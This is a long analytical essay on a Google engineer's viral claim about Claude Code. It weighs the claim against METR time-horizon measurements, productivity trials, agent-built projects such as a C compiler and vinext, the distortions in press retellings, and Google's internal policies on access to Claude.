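The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She works at METR but does not take the number literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she guessed that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this guess much too conservative, but it turned out close to November's figure. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the guess and the November figure aren't strictly comparable.

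*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a more generous figure of about a work week for recent models, which is still only a fiftieth of a year. Task length would have to double about six more times to close the remaining factor of 74, which would take about 22 months at the current rate. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long or whether METR could still measure it, since people would need to spend a year on each task.

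### Why a horizon is not a speed

METR bases a model's time horizon on how long tasks take humans, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours. A model that solves a task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes many hours. The horizon of Opus 4.5 therefore can't show how much Claude Code could do in the hour Dogan described.

A time horizon also can't measure a team's project, because METR's tasks are for one person working alone from written instructions. Ten engineers working for a year put in 20,000 hours, but some of those hours go to meetings and abandoned designs. Adding an eleventh engineer would raise the total without making the problem harder.

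A model can also complete projects far longer than its horizon if someone can divide them into parts and check each one. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. Its chance of getting all ten right is 11 percent. With a perfect check and up to three tries at each part, the chance rises to 92 percent. Without a reliable check, there would be no way to tell which parts to redo.

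For a project like Dogan's, it is more useful to know how long a skilled engineer would have needed to write the toy version from the same prompt, but she didn't say. If it would have taken two working days, the formula with the invented *k* gives Opus 4.5 about a one in three chance of completing it unaided. Dogan could also step in when something went wrong, which METR's testers don't do, so a good result would be impressive for the time but not extremely unlikely.

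### How agents do on companies' own work

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, which is less common in ordinary work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* claimed that the company's agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI's figures from November are less favorable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. A success rate close to half suggests a horizon of roughly three hours on this work, about a ninth of the best figure on METR's tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The inference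 result is closer to Dogan's field because inference code is infrastructure.

The gap looks even larger at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated the length of task that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80 percent of the time. Faisal gives Naam's results as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam derived those estimates from another index of AI ability, not from METR's own measurements. Some tasks that employees give agents may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, but a factor of 30 or more is hard to explain entirely that way.

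METR has tried to measure work that calls for judgment by asking models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models are improving here too. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend yet.

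Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress and found it in three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check automatically. It warned that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. Choosing an orchestrator for many teams at Google seems more like designing a useful test than solving a problem with a known answer.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

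Time horizons come from tests of models working alone. To find out how much AI helps a person, METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025, when Claude Code was new. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects were demanding and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

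Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, 246 in all, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. Those who could use it mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, reported their hours and earned $150 an hour. The researchers estimated:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

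The developers had expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

The result is a good reason to distrust even experts' impressions of how fast they work with AI. But the developers' guess was off by a factor of only about 1.5. Dogan compared an hour with weeks or months of her team's work, and an error of that size could not explain the difference. There is more reason to question what Claude Code produced in that hour than how long it took.

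Dogan's task also suited AI much better. The developers in the trial were changing mature code that they knew well and that other people would review, while she started from scratch on a program that didn't have to fit into an existing system. Becker and colleagues warned against applying their result to other settings or later models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but its method no longer worked well because developers' habits had changed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, while others held back tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. This removed cases where AI would probably have saved the most time, so the measured benefit was likely too small. METR had also cut the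 pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered.

Some developers ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to measure. A developer who finishes two tasks side by side in an hour and records an hour for each has logged two hours of work. Despite these problems, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models probably speed developers up meaningfully. Better models are probably one reason for the change since the first trial, and developers may also have learned to use the tools better.

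In a later pilot, METR avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task and can't show how either group would have done without AI.

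Faster individual work doesn't always mean a company produces more. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 firms, including code changes and calendar events. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at recent adopters with changes at other firms. Coding agents raised productivity in coding, but output rose by less because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

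All these measured speed-ups are tiny next to the nearly 2,000-fold difference between a working year and an hour. But they are averages over real work, most of which involves more than writing a new program. Individual projects better show how much code an agent can produce when conditions favour it.

### A C compiler in two weeks

A month after Dogan's post, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published a C compiler that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written in parallel. This is the compiler whose reviewer thought AI excels at assembling known techniques. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions over two weeks. Model use cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line.

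Carlini used no orchestrator. Each agent worked in its own container, claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, and merged its changes with the others' when it finished. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. So 16 agents could work together for two weeks with a very simple setup, as long as somebody could restart a failed session without much loss.

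He put much of his own effort into the tests. C has a published standard and large existing test suites, so the agents could usually tell whether they had made a mistake. This worked less well when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because it is one enormous program. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used compiler that already worked:

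1. A script picked a random set of the kernel's files and compiled them with Claude's compiler.
2. GCC compiled all the others.
3. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files from Claude's compiler, and the script could narrow them down further.
4. Each agent could then work on a different bug in a different file.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still had to call GCC for one part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable program, were buggy. Its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. By the end, new features and fixes often broke things that already worked.

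Carlini had tried earlier models on the same project. Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. If Dogan used Opus 4.5, this result is a warning that a working demonstration can be far from dependable software, even in a field with excellent tests.

### A web framework in one week

Later in February, the internet company Cloudflare released vinext, a replacement for Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager there, directed an AI model that wrote almost all of the code in about a week for about $1,100. Cloudflare said that vinext covered 94 percent of the Next.js 16 programming interface. In early benchmarks, it built websites up to four times as fast as Next.js.

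Faulkner first spent a couple of hours working out the architecture with Claude. He then mostly gave the agent a defined piece of work, let it write the code and tests, and had it revise until the tests passed. He often had to redirect it. Vinext ended up with more than 1,700 small tests and 380 that used a browser, some of which came directly from Next.js's test suite.

The project also depended on much earlier human work. Next.js has extensive documentation and years of public examples, and Vite, an existing website-building tool, handled much of the underlying technical work. Cloudflare listed these, along with better models, among the reasons the project was possible. Its engineer didn't have to decide what a web framework should do, because the developers of Next.js had already done so.

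Cloudflare called vinext experimental, and at launch it couldn't prepare pages in advance when building a site, which is a common way to make them load quickly. Within days Vercel, the company behind Next.js, said it had found seven security vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. Vercel had an interest in finding faults in a competitor's replacement for its product. But security flaws would be expected from this method, because tests copied from Next.js mainly check that ordinary requests get the right response.

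### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Both projects were demonstrations by companies with something to sell, and readers can't tell how many similar attempts failed. MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR, is more systematic. An agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way as an existing one. It can run the original and see examples of its correct output, but can't read its source code. The researchers then compare the two programs' outputs.

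In early results from April 2026, Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a set of tools for biologists who study evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The researchers guessed that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Even two weeks is 80 working hours, more than six times the time horizon METR measured for the same model. The result fits the calculation about dividing a project into parts, because the agent could test one command at a time against a program that always gave the right answer. Gotree's code is public, however, so the model may have seen some of it in training.

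### What a precise target changes

The agents in these projects could settle most questions by running an existing program. They could compile a line of C with GCC to see what it should do, or run a gotree command to see how it behaved. As far as anyone outside Google knows, Dogan's description contained no comparable reference.

| | C compiler | Vinext | Dogan's prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two weeks | About one week | An hour, with more work afterwards |
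| Cost of model use | Just under $20,000 | About $1,100 | Unpublished |
| Precise target | C standard, test suites, GCC | Next.js, its documentation and tests | None known |
| Who judged the result | Mostly automatic tests | Tests and an engineer | Dogan |
| Known limits | Slow output, relied on GCC for one part | Experimental, security flaws | Toy version, not production grade |

Some parts of an orchestrator have precise targets that a test can check, such as not paying a supplier twice after a crash. A test can't determine whether the orchestrator should favour short jobs or agents that run for days.

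If Google had given Claude Code a finished 2025 version of its system and all of that version's tests, the agent would have faced much the same job as in MirrorCode, and it might well have produced a close copy in days. That copy would have depended on Google's year of work as heavily as vinext depended on Next.js. Dogan gave the agent much less, so her result probably matched Google's system less closely, but the agent also had to make more of the design decisions itself.

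The C compiler shows why comparing the two durations is misleading. Claude's agents built it in two weeks, while GCC, first released in 1987, has been in development for almost 40 years. But GCC's developers also added other languages, supported many more processors and made the compiled programs run fast, and Claude's agents used the finished GCC to find their own mistakes.

Dogan's speed in getting a first version seems to generalise. Other people have used agents to write large programs in days, with results that outsiders could examine. The tools have also improved a lot since she tried them. But even with far better targets than hers, the two company projects took one to two weeks and still weren't ready to replace the originals.

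## How much one engineer's post can prove

Most people who heard about Dogan's result read her post or a summary of it, without a measured test to compare it with, and treated it as evidence in its own right. PPC Land reported that the post got 5.4 million views "within hours", but the same article quotes replies from 4 January, so the count probably dates from at least a day after the post.

A Hacker News commenter later said that Dogan's first post had 8.4 million views and that her thread of 4 January, which gave her fullest explanation, had 277,000. If those numbers are right, the claim got about 30 times as many views on X as the explanation did. However, a view only means that a post appeared on a screen, and some people will have read the explanation in the press instead.

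Many programmers were alarmed. In *The Influentists*, Antonin Carette described an immediate wave of "doom-posting" about the future of software engineering, though he added that there had been one every week for a year. Others joked about it. One person on X wrote that everyone was dropping Gemini for coding. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, the user threethirtytwo wrote that one engineer with AI would now do the work of ten, leaving the other nine free to update their resumes.

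### What the retellings changed

Dogan wrote that "it generated what we built last year in an hour." Rohan Paul, an AI engineer with an audience on X, restated this as "matched 1 year of team output in 1 hour". That is a bigger claim, because a year of team output includes everything the team made, and Dogan was talking about one kind of system.

SlashGear's *Google Programmer Claims AI Solved A Problem That Took Human Coders* started from Paul's version. It described Dogan as a commenter who revealed herself to be the engineer Paul had cited, although the words it quoted came from her own post, which Paul was evidently passing on. It left out "toy version" but reported that she had stressed that Claude Code found no new or creative solutions, a useful caveat that few other outlets mentioned.

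ARY News' *Gemini tech chief reveals Claude Code solved year-long problem in one hour* (2026) was less careful. Dogan is a principal engineer, not a tech chief. ARY News also altered her sentence inside quotation marks, changing "built" to "developed" and "in an hour" to "in just an hour". It said the output would need human refinement, but concluded that AI was taking over the time engineers spend on planning. Dogan had written nearly the opposite two days earlier, saying that the insight takes years and that building is now the easy part.

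None of these outlets claimed that Claude Code's program was better than Google's. "Solved" is still wrong, because Google's difficulty was choosing between versions.

Two Indian outlets included the main caveat in the text but not in the headline. Storyboard18's *One year of Google’s work done in an hour by Claude Code* (2026) included the words "toy version". It also quoted Dogan as calling the tool's design choices "shocking". She used "surprised" in her statement of 4 January, though the stronger word may come from another reply. M (2026), in *'This Isn't Funny'*, reported that the program was not ready for production and that Dogan's team had already built several versions, but changed the year to "over a year".

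By the end of January, press coverage was dropping the caveats. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, wrote that a senior Google engineer "said it recreated a year's worth of work in an hour". Nolan included this among signs of the tool's popularity, along with praise from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and stories of people using it to file their taxes. A month later, more than seven weeks after Dogan's clarification, Fortune (2026) used almost the same sentence in an article about whether the job title of software engineer could disappear by the end of the year.

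Mammoth Times' *The Hour That Shook Silicon Valley* (2026), the most inflated version of the story, is a press release from TokenRing AI, which sells software for orchestrating agents. It concluded that the year-long development cycle for core features was over. But it also concedes that Claude Code had made a prototype and that the last 30 percent of the work still needs senior people, which makes the conclusion hard to defend.

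New York Magazine used the post more sensibly. Its opening paragraphs, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *How Claude Reset the AI Race* (2026), list Dogan's post among the "strange signals" coming from AI users on X over the holidays. The post is good evidence of the mood, because all that matters for that is that she wrote it. But the magazine also wrote that the tool had replicated a year of her team's work.

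Willison handled it best, putting the claim and its caveats, "not perfect" and "toy version", in a single quotation. The Decoder reported on 3 January that the result "matches" what the team had been building, but its article mentioned a simplified version from the start, and it added Dogan's clarification at the top the next day.

### Carette's criticism

Carette coined the word "influentists" for members of a technical or scientific community who use their large audiences to spread claims that are unproven at best and deliberately misleading at worst. He wrote warmly about Dogan's earlier work on Go. He read her first post as comparing an hour of Claude Code's work with "weeks or months" of a team's, a milder claim than most journalists took from it. His essay makes five complaints that apply to her case.

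He objects first that people like Dogan present an anecdote as a universal truth. He cites her opening, "I'm not joking and this isn't funny", alongside a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about never having felt so far behind as a programmer. Her opening is dramatic, but the rest of the post concerns one problem and one attempt, and she soon advised sceptics to run a test of their own. The complaint fits her later thread better. There she made the general claim that it is "totally trivial today" to take one's knowledge and build it again, and her only example was a toy.

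His best point is that Dogan gave no proof. She could not publish Google's internal work, and her invitation to readers to try the tool was a fair substitute in that it let them find out what it could do for them. But they couldn't use it to check her result, because each would be testing a different problem with a different prompt, and a failure would not count against what she had reported.

Programmers on Hacker News gave some innocent reasons for keeping prompts private, including that prompts can be dull or embarrassing and that publishing them invites mockery. One hobbyist said he constantly backtracks, edits by hand and switches between conversations, so keeping a proper record would get in the way of the work.

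Carette also accuses influentists of "strategic ambiguity", meaning that they word a claim vaguely enough to retreat to a clarification when experts object. Dogan's first post was ambiguous, but little suggests that this was strategic, since her early replies already called the program a toy version. Carette later softened the charge in a comment copied on frontpage, writing that the essay did not target anyone in particular and that Dogan was one example among many. That seems slightly inconsistent with the essay, which opens with her post and analyses it in detail.

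Carette's fourth complaint is that viral demonstrations leave out the expertise behind them, which makes the tool look more autonomous than it is. Dogan didn't hide her expertise, since she told people to try the tool in a field where they were already experts. Carette also writes that she guided the AI with architectural concepts from her earlier work, but he couldn't know this because he hadn't seen the prompt either.

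A Hacker News user compared the case to a counting horse, which another user identified as Clever Hans. Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he stopped tapping when he noticed small, involuntary movements by people who knew the answer. He failed when the questioner didn't know it. A language model could similarly do better when the person writing the prompt already knows the solution. The comparison is limited, though, because Hans's taps were useless without someone who knew the answer, while Dogan ended up with a program that she considered a useful starting point.

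Carette worries about junior developers, who see such posts and feel they are failing because they can't reproduce a year's work in an hour. He gives no evidence for this, but it is plausible. One reader of his essay reported that their anxiety about falling behind fell sharply once they realised how many of these stories were exaggerated. Dogan's advice doesn't help much here, because a junior developer has no field of expertise in which to run the test. Much of the blame belongs to the retellings, though, since a junior who read Willison's version would have learned in the same few lines that the program was a toy.

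Carette ends by arguing that a truly revolutionary tool would not need a viral thread, because its results would be obvious. This doesn't follow, since people post excitedly about good tools as well as bad ones. Nor does one weak anecdote show that coding agents are weak. METR's measurements and the published builds are much better evidence of what the agents can do, and they show large and rapid gains.

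### The argument on Hacker News

People discussing The Decoder's story made many of the same points, but less patiently. One, 63stack, asked why nobody had shared a prompt that was only three paragraphs long, and blamed reporters for not asking to see it. Another, strange_quark, complained that people who ask for the prompt or the program are always refused.

The user martythemaniak guessed that Claude Code can write 1,000 to 3,000 lines of good code in an hour. If that equalled the team's output for the year, Google's engineers had together written about ten lines a day (4 to 12, assuming 250 working days). He thought this absurd and concluded that the team had spent the year learning, building versions it discarded and waiting for other people. His estimate of the tool's speed is a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

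Two users disagreed about what Dogan had claimed. OJFord thought the team had spent the year disagreeing about the approach, so a tool that "just did the code part" had not helped with the real problem. The user oncallthrow understood her to mean that Claude Code was given the problem without the solution and reached on its own the answer Google had argued over for months, though he allowed that this might have been a coincidence. OJFord replied that even then, people at Google would have had to agree that it was the answer. Both readings fit the post, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from it.

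Defenders also made some fair complaints. When one user wrote that the story reflected more on Google's engineers than on Claude Code, threethirtytwo answered that Google is famously hard to get into, and that critics should give a reason for doubting the claim instead of attacking the competence of the people involved. He accepted the missing prompt as such a reason. Another user, falcor84, accused the critics of moving the goalposts, saying that nobody had claimed Claude Code did everything a team does in a year. Dogan hadn't claimed that, but the articles in Fortune came close to it.

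### Weighing Dogan's word

Historians and courts give more weight to a witness who was in a position to know and had little reason to exaggerate. Dogan was in a position to know. She had spent a year with systems of this kind and could read the code, so her opinion of its architecture deserves far more weight than an outsider's. Her opinion on whether the program would survive a crash deserves less, because even an expert has to test that.

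Dogan was also praising a rival of the product she works on, which is usually a sign of sincerity. But a Hacker News user called rvz pointed out that Google owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, and argued that people in the industry hype AI because they hold shares in it. This seems a weak explanation of Dogan's post, since a Google employee would gain very little from one viral post about Anthropic, and the post embarrassed her own employer. It is more likely that she was frustrated with red tape and was biased toward a story about a tool that seemed to skip it.

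Against this, outsiders have no prompt, code or log, and there was only one reported run. Dogan also chose the problem and judged the result herself. None of this suggests that she was dishonest. An honest expert can still be lucky. Suppose that a coding agent has a one in five chance of producing something this impressive, and that an engineer tries it on ten problems over a holiday. The chance of at least one striking result is:

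1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Dogan did not say whether she had tried Claude Code on other problems or started this one more than once. If she had said this was her first attempt, the post would be considerably stronger evidence of what the tool usually does.

### Why striking results spread

The same problem is much worse across thousands of people, because readers see only the results that someone chose to post and others chose to share. In an invented example, 1,000 engineers test a coding agent on a problem they know well, and 20 get a result as striking as Dogan's. Half of those 20 post about it, but only one in a hundred of the other 980 do, because an average result seems less worth posting.

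That makes 10 striking posts and about 10 dull ones, so striking results are half of the posts but only 2 percent of the attempts. If each striking post also gets 100 times as many views as a dull one, then:

share of views = (100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9.8) = 0.99

The table repeats the calculation for better tools.

| Attempts with a striking result | Share of posts | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
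| 2% | 51% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 85% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.98% |

Someone scrolling through X would see almost nothing but triumphs whether a tool amazed one expert in 50 or one in two, so they could not tell which was true. The difference would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to rely on the tool.

Spectacular failures spread on social media too. Noam Brown's story about Claude Code and the missing seven dollars reached plenty of people. Ordinary results, in which the tool saves an afternoon or needs a lot of correction, are the least likely to spread. The user oncallthrow noticed something similar within single projects. He found Claude excellent for the first 80 percent of a job and a struggle for the last 20, and thought that influencers and casual users only experience the first part.

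Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the list of attempts before anyone knows how they will turn out, as METR did when developers named their tasks in advance. Collecting more viral posts can't replace that, because every post was selected in the same way.

### What the post can support

Selection does much less to weaken a claim that something happened at all. One honest report from a competent judge is enough to show that Claude Code could produce an impressive prototype. Claims about how often this happens, why it happened, or what the prototype was equivalent to need more evidence.

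| Claim | Support from Dogan's posts | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code gave an expert a useful prototype in about an hour | Good | None, for readers who trust her |
| A senior engineer at a competitor was surprised by its quality | Good | None |
| The prototype had the architecture she preferred | Moderate | The code and a description of that architecture |
| The tool found the design by itself | Weak | The prompt, the log and repeated runs |
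| Other engineers would get similar results | Weak | Many attempts, listed in advance |
| The prototype could replace Google's system | None, and she denied that it was production grade | Both programs and tests of each |
| An hour replaced a year of a team's work | None | A record of how the team spent the year |
| Programming jobs will disappear | None | Employment data |

A version that others could check would have included:

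- the three paragraphs, word for word
- the name of the model, the version of Claude Code and any standing instructions it had
- the session log, with times
- the code as it stood after that hour, separate from anything she changed over the weekend
- the tests and their results, including at least one crash at an awkward moment
- the number of attempts, with the ones she abandoned
- a short description of her ideal architecture, written before the session
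- the opinion of a second engineer, preferably one who favoured a different design

Publishing the description of the ideal architecture might have revealed something about Google's plans. Dogan could have kept it private and asked a colleague to compare it with what Claude Code built.

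## Google's coding tools and its engineers' access to Claude

Dogan's job helped make her post news well beyond the small group of people who build orchestrators. She works on the Gemini API, and Gemini competes with the models inside Claude Code, so readers could easily take her praise as an admission that Google had fallen behind. Such an admission would have been surprising in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed its rivals in late 2025 and pushed OpenAI to declare a "code red".

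Dogan didn't compare the two companies' tools. She never said she had given Gemini the same three paragraphs, so her post can't show that Gemini would have done worse. Her reply that Google was working hard on "the models and the harness" is better evidence, because she didn't dispute that Gemini had some way to go. Both matter, since a model can do very well in conversation and still be a poor coding agent if it had too little training on long tasks or its harness gives it clumsy tools. The Decoder also quotes her saying Claude Code had left her "more motivated to push us all forward".

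Dogan had mentioned a rule that Claude Code was only for open-source projects, which limited what she could test. She couldn't give the tool her team's code or ask it to fix a fault in the real system. A toy version without proprietary details was probably close to the most she could try.

### Why a company restricts outside tools

Telecomlive's *Google tells software engineers that they need permission to…*, which summarises a Business Insider report, describes a June email from Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google. She told staff to use only internal AI models for coding and to get management's approval before using outside AI tools for anything else. The email probably dates from 2025, since the guidelines were new and Dogan described a similar rule in January 2026.

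The Claude Code team uses its own product, a practice programmers call "dogfooding". Its main benefit is that employees run into faults before customers do and can complain directly to the people who can fix them.

Secrecy is another reason. A coding agent sends the files it reads to whoever runs the model, and at Google those files might describe unreleased products. A contract can limit what the supplier keeps, but a company may not want to rely on one with a direct competitor.

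Limiting engineers to Google's own tools may leave them with a worse tool, and at Google's size even a small difference adds up. If a better tool saved 40,000 engineers an hour a week each, the company would gain about 21 years of one person's work every week. The people who build Google's tools also learn less about what a rival does well if they can't use the rival's tool for real work. And when employees have little choice, heavy use of the company's tool is weak evidence that they like it.

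### Scattered products and unequal access

No published account links Dogan's post to anything Google did later, but the same issues came up repeatedly over the rest of the year. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google's leaders were anxious about falling behind in AI coding (Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* reproduces a long extract). Google had spread Gemini's coding abilities across half a dozen products with different names. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud, Google Core, Google Labs and Android were all pushing AI coding in different ways, and it wasn't clear who was in charge. Dogan's team had also struggled to get agreement on an orchestrator.

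Bloomberg's sources said Google banned most employees from using Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex because of security concerns, though employees with a business case could ask for an exception. Three former employees said some DeepMind teams used Claude Code, including teams working on the Gemini model and on internal applications. This access is broader than the open-source rule Dogan described in January. She may have given only the general rule, or Google may have granted more exceptions by April.

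The exceptions caused resentment. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026), another summary of Business Insider's reporting, says that one proposal to treat everyone equally was to remove all access to Claude. DeepMind objected strongly, and several engineers reportedly threatened to leave. If the report is right, some of the people best placed to improve Gemini thought they needed a competitor's model to do their work well.

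Google counted AI use in performance reviews, but a former employee told Bloomberg that engineers who tried the internal tools often hit capacity limits because many projects were competing for computing power. Former employees also described a clash between AI researchers who wanted to move as fast as possible and senior engineers with exacting standards for code. That disagreement is partly about how much checking code needs before other people rely on it, so a better model would not settle it.

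### Steve Yegge's criticism

The dispute became public that month when Steve Yegge, who had launched the orchestrator Gas Town in January, posted about a conversation with a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. Willison copied the main posts onto his weblog. Yegge wrote that Google's engineers had adopted AI to about the same extent as those at John Deere, the tractor company. He divided engineers at most companies, Google included, into three groups:

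- 20 percent were power users of coding agents.
- 60 percent still used Cursor or a similar chat tool.
- 20 percent refused to use AI at all.

He was accusing Google of being ordinary, which stung because the company is supposed to be a leader in AI. He blamed a long industry-wide hiring freeze, which he said had kept out newcomers who could have told Google how far behind it was.

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, called the post "completely false and just pure clickbait" and suggested that Yegge's friend "do some actual work". Addy Osmani, replying on Google's behalf, said that over 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agentic coding every week, with Google's own versions of its tools and custom models. He said they also had access to orchestrators, but did not say whether any came from Dogan's team.

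Osmani's figure makes the strictest reading of Yegge's claim implausible. If only the top fifth of engineers used agents, Google would need 200,000 software engineers to have 40,000 users. But Cursor can also run agents, so some of Yegge's middle group may use them occasionally. The two accounts would then be compatible if Google has at least 50,000 software engineers, because the top two groups would include at least 40,000 people. Osmani also counts engineers who try an agent once a week the same as those who run several all day, and Yegge was mainly interested in those who run several all day.

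A week later Yegge said that Google employees from several parts of the company had contacted him anonymously and broadly confirmed what he had written. People who disagreed had less reason to contact him privately, so these accounts are weak support for his percentages. They are better evidence that some engineers were unhappy, which reporting by Bloomberg and Business Insider also suggests.

### The strike team

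Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) relayed an April report by The Information that Google was forming a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to build better coding models. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at DeepMind, was in charge. DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin were also involved. In a leaked memo, Brin wrote that Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn its models into "primary developers".

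The plan included models trained on Google's private code. These could learn in-house libraries and conventions that no outside model has seen, so they might do better than Claude on Google's own work even if they were weaker in general. But Google reportedly can't release models trained on that code. Engineers who use them would be testing models that customers never get, and Google would lose part of the benefit of having its employees use its own products.

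Kavukcuoglu was also working to combine Google's coding tools into one system built around Antigravity, its platform for coding agents, according to Business Today. That project covered the harness, while Borgeaud's team worked on the models. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, was also helping with AI coding. Jumper left for Anthropic in June, according to Nolan.

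Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, had said in February that AI was writing about half of the company's code. Boris Cherny said earlier in the year that AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's. Neither percentage shows how much the tools did by themselves, though the comparison makes Google look slow. Code can count as AI-written if an engineer accepted it line by line, which according to Dogan was possible in 2022, or if an agent built a whole feature overnight. Google also has far more old code than Anthropic, and changing old code safely is harder than writing new code.

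When reporters asked about the internal tools, a Google spokesperson said the company was seeing "tremendous adoption". Google was also holding mandatory training sessions, requiring AI for certain tasks, and tracking how much employees used Jetski, its internal coding tool. These measures would probably have raised adoption even if many engineers preferred Claude.

By August, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had failed to make coding a priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. By this account, Google neglected coding agents in the same year that Dogan's team was comparing ways to coordinate them. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and said its teams were focused on it.

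Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August to become DeepMind's chairman, and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Some outsiders linked the change to coding. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, as saying Google had to catch up on coding while Hassabis cared more about other research. Google did not attribute the change to late models.

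### Claude for Google's engineers

In September, Business Insider reported that Google was letting all its engineers use Claude for coding. *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that engineers could use Claude Opus 5 through Antigravity, within quotas. A Google spokesperson confirmed that engineers could use selected outside models alongside Gemini for specialised work.

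This change gave engineers Anthropic's model inside Google's harness, Antigravity, but not Claude Code itself. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Google 開放工程師使用 Claude AI 模型整合趨勢挑戰內部自研* (2026) described it as the end of Google's restrictions on tools such as Claude Code and Codex, but the spokesperson's statement in the same article covers only models used through Antigravity. Google did not disclose the size of the quotas, which affects how useful the access is. A few requests a day would help with an occasional hard problem, but a day's work with an agent can take hundreds.

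The arrangement keeps some of the benefits of having engineers use Google's own products. They still test Antigravity whichever model they choose, and Google can see which tasks they give to Claude. A pattern in those choices would show the Gemini team where its model is weak, which the team couldn't learn this way if Google banned Claude.

Google's relationship with Anthropic also made the old rule look odd. 商傳媒 puts Google's investment in Anthropic at up to $40 billion, and Google sells Claude to its cloud customers. In October, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced a version that Anthropic manages, alongside the existing one that Google manages. A version that Google manages could ease the worry about secrecy, because Google's code need not go to Anthropic's machines. Neither news report explains whether the engineers' access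 works that way.

Amazon had also relaxed its rules earlier in 2026, letting its employees use Claude and Codex after they complained, according to 商傳媒.

### Where Gemini stands in coding

Google's models improved quickly that autumn. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests coding agents as combinations of a model and a harness. In October its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon in Antigravity second, behind Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, and noted that Google had "historically underperformed in this area".

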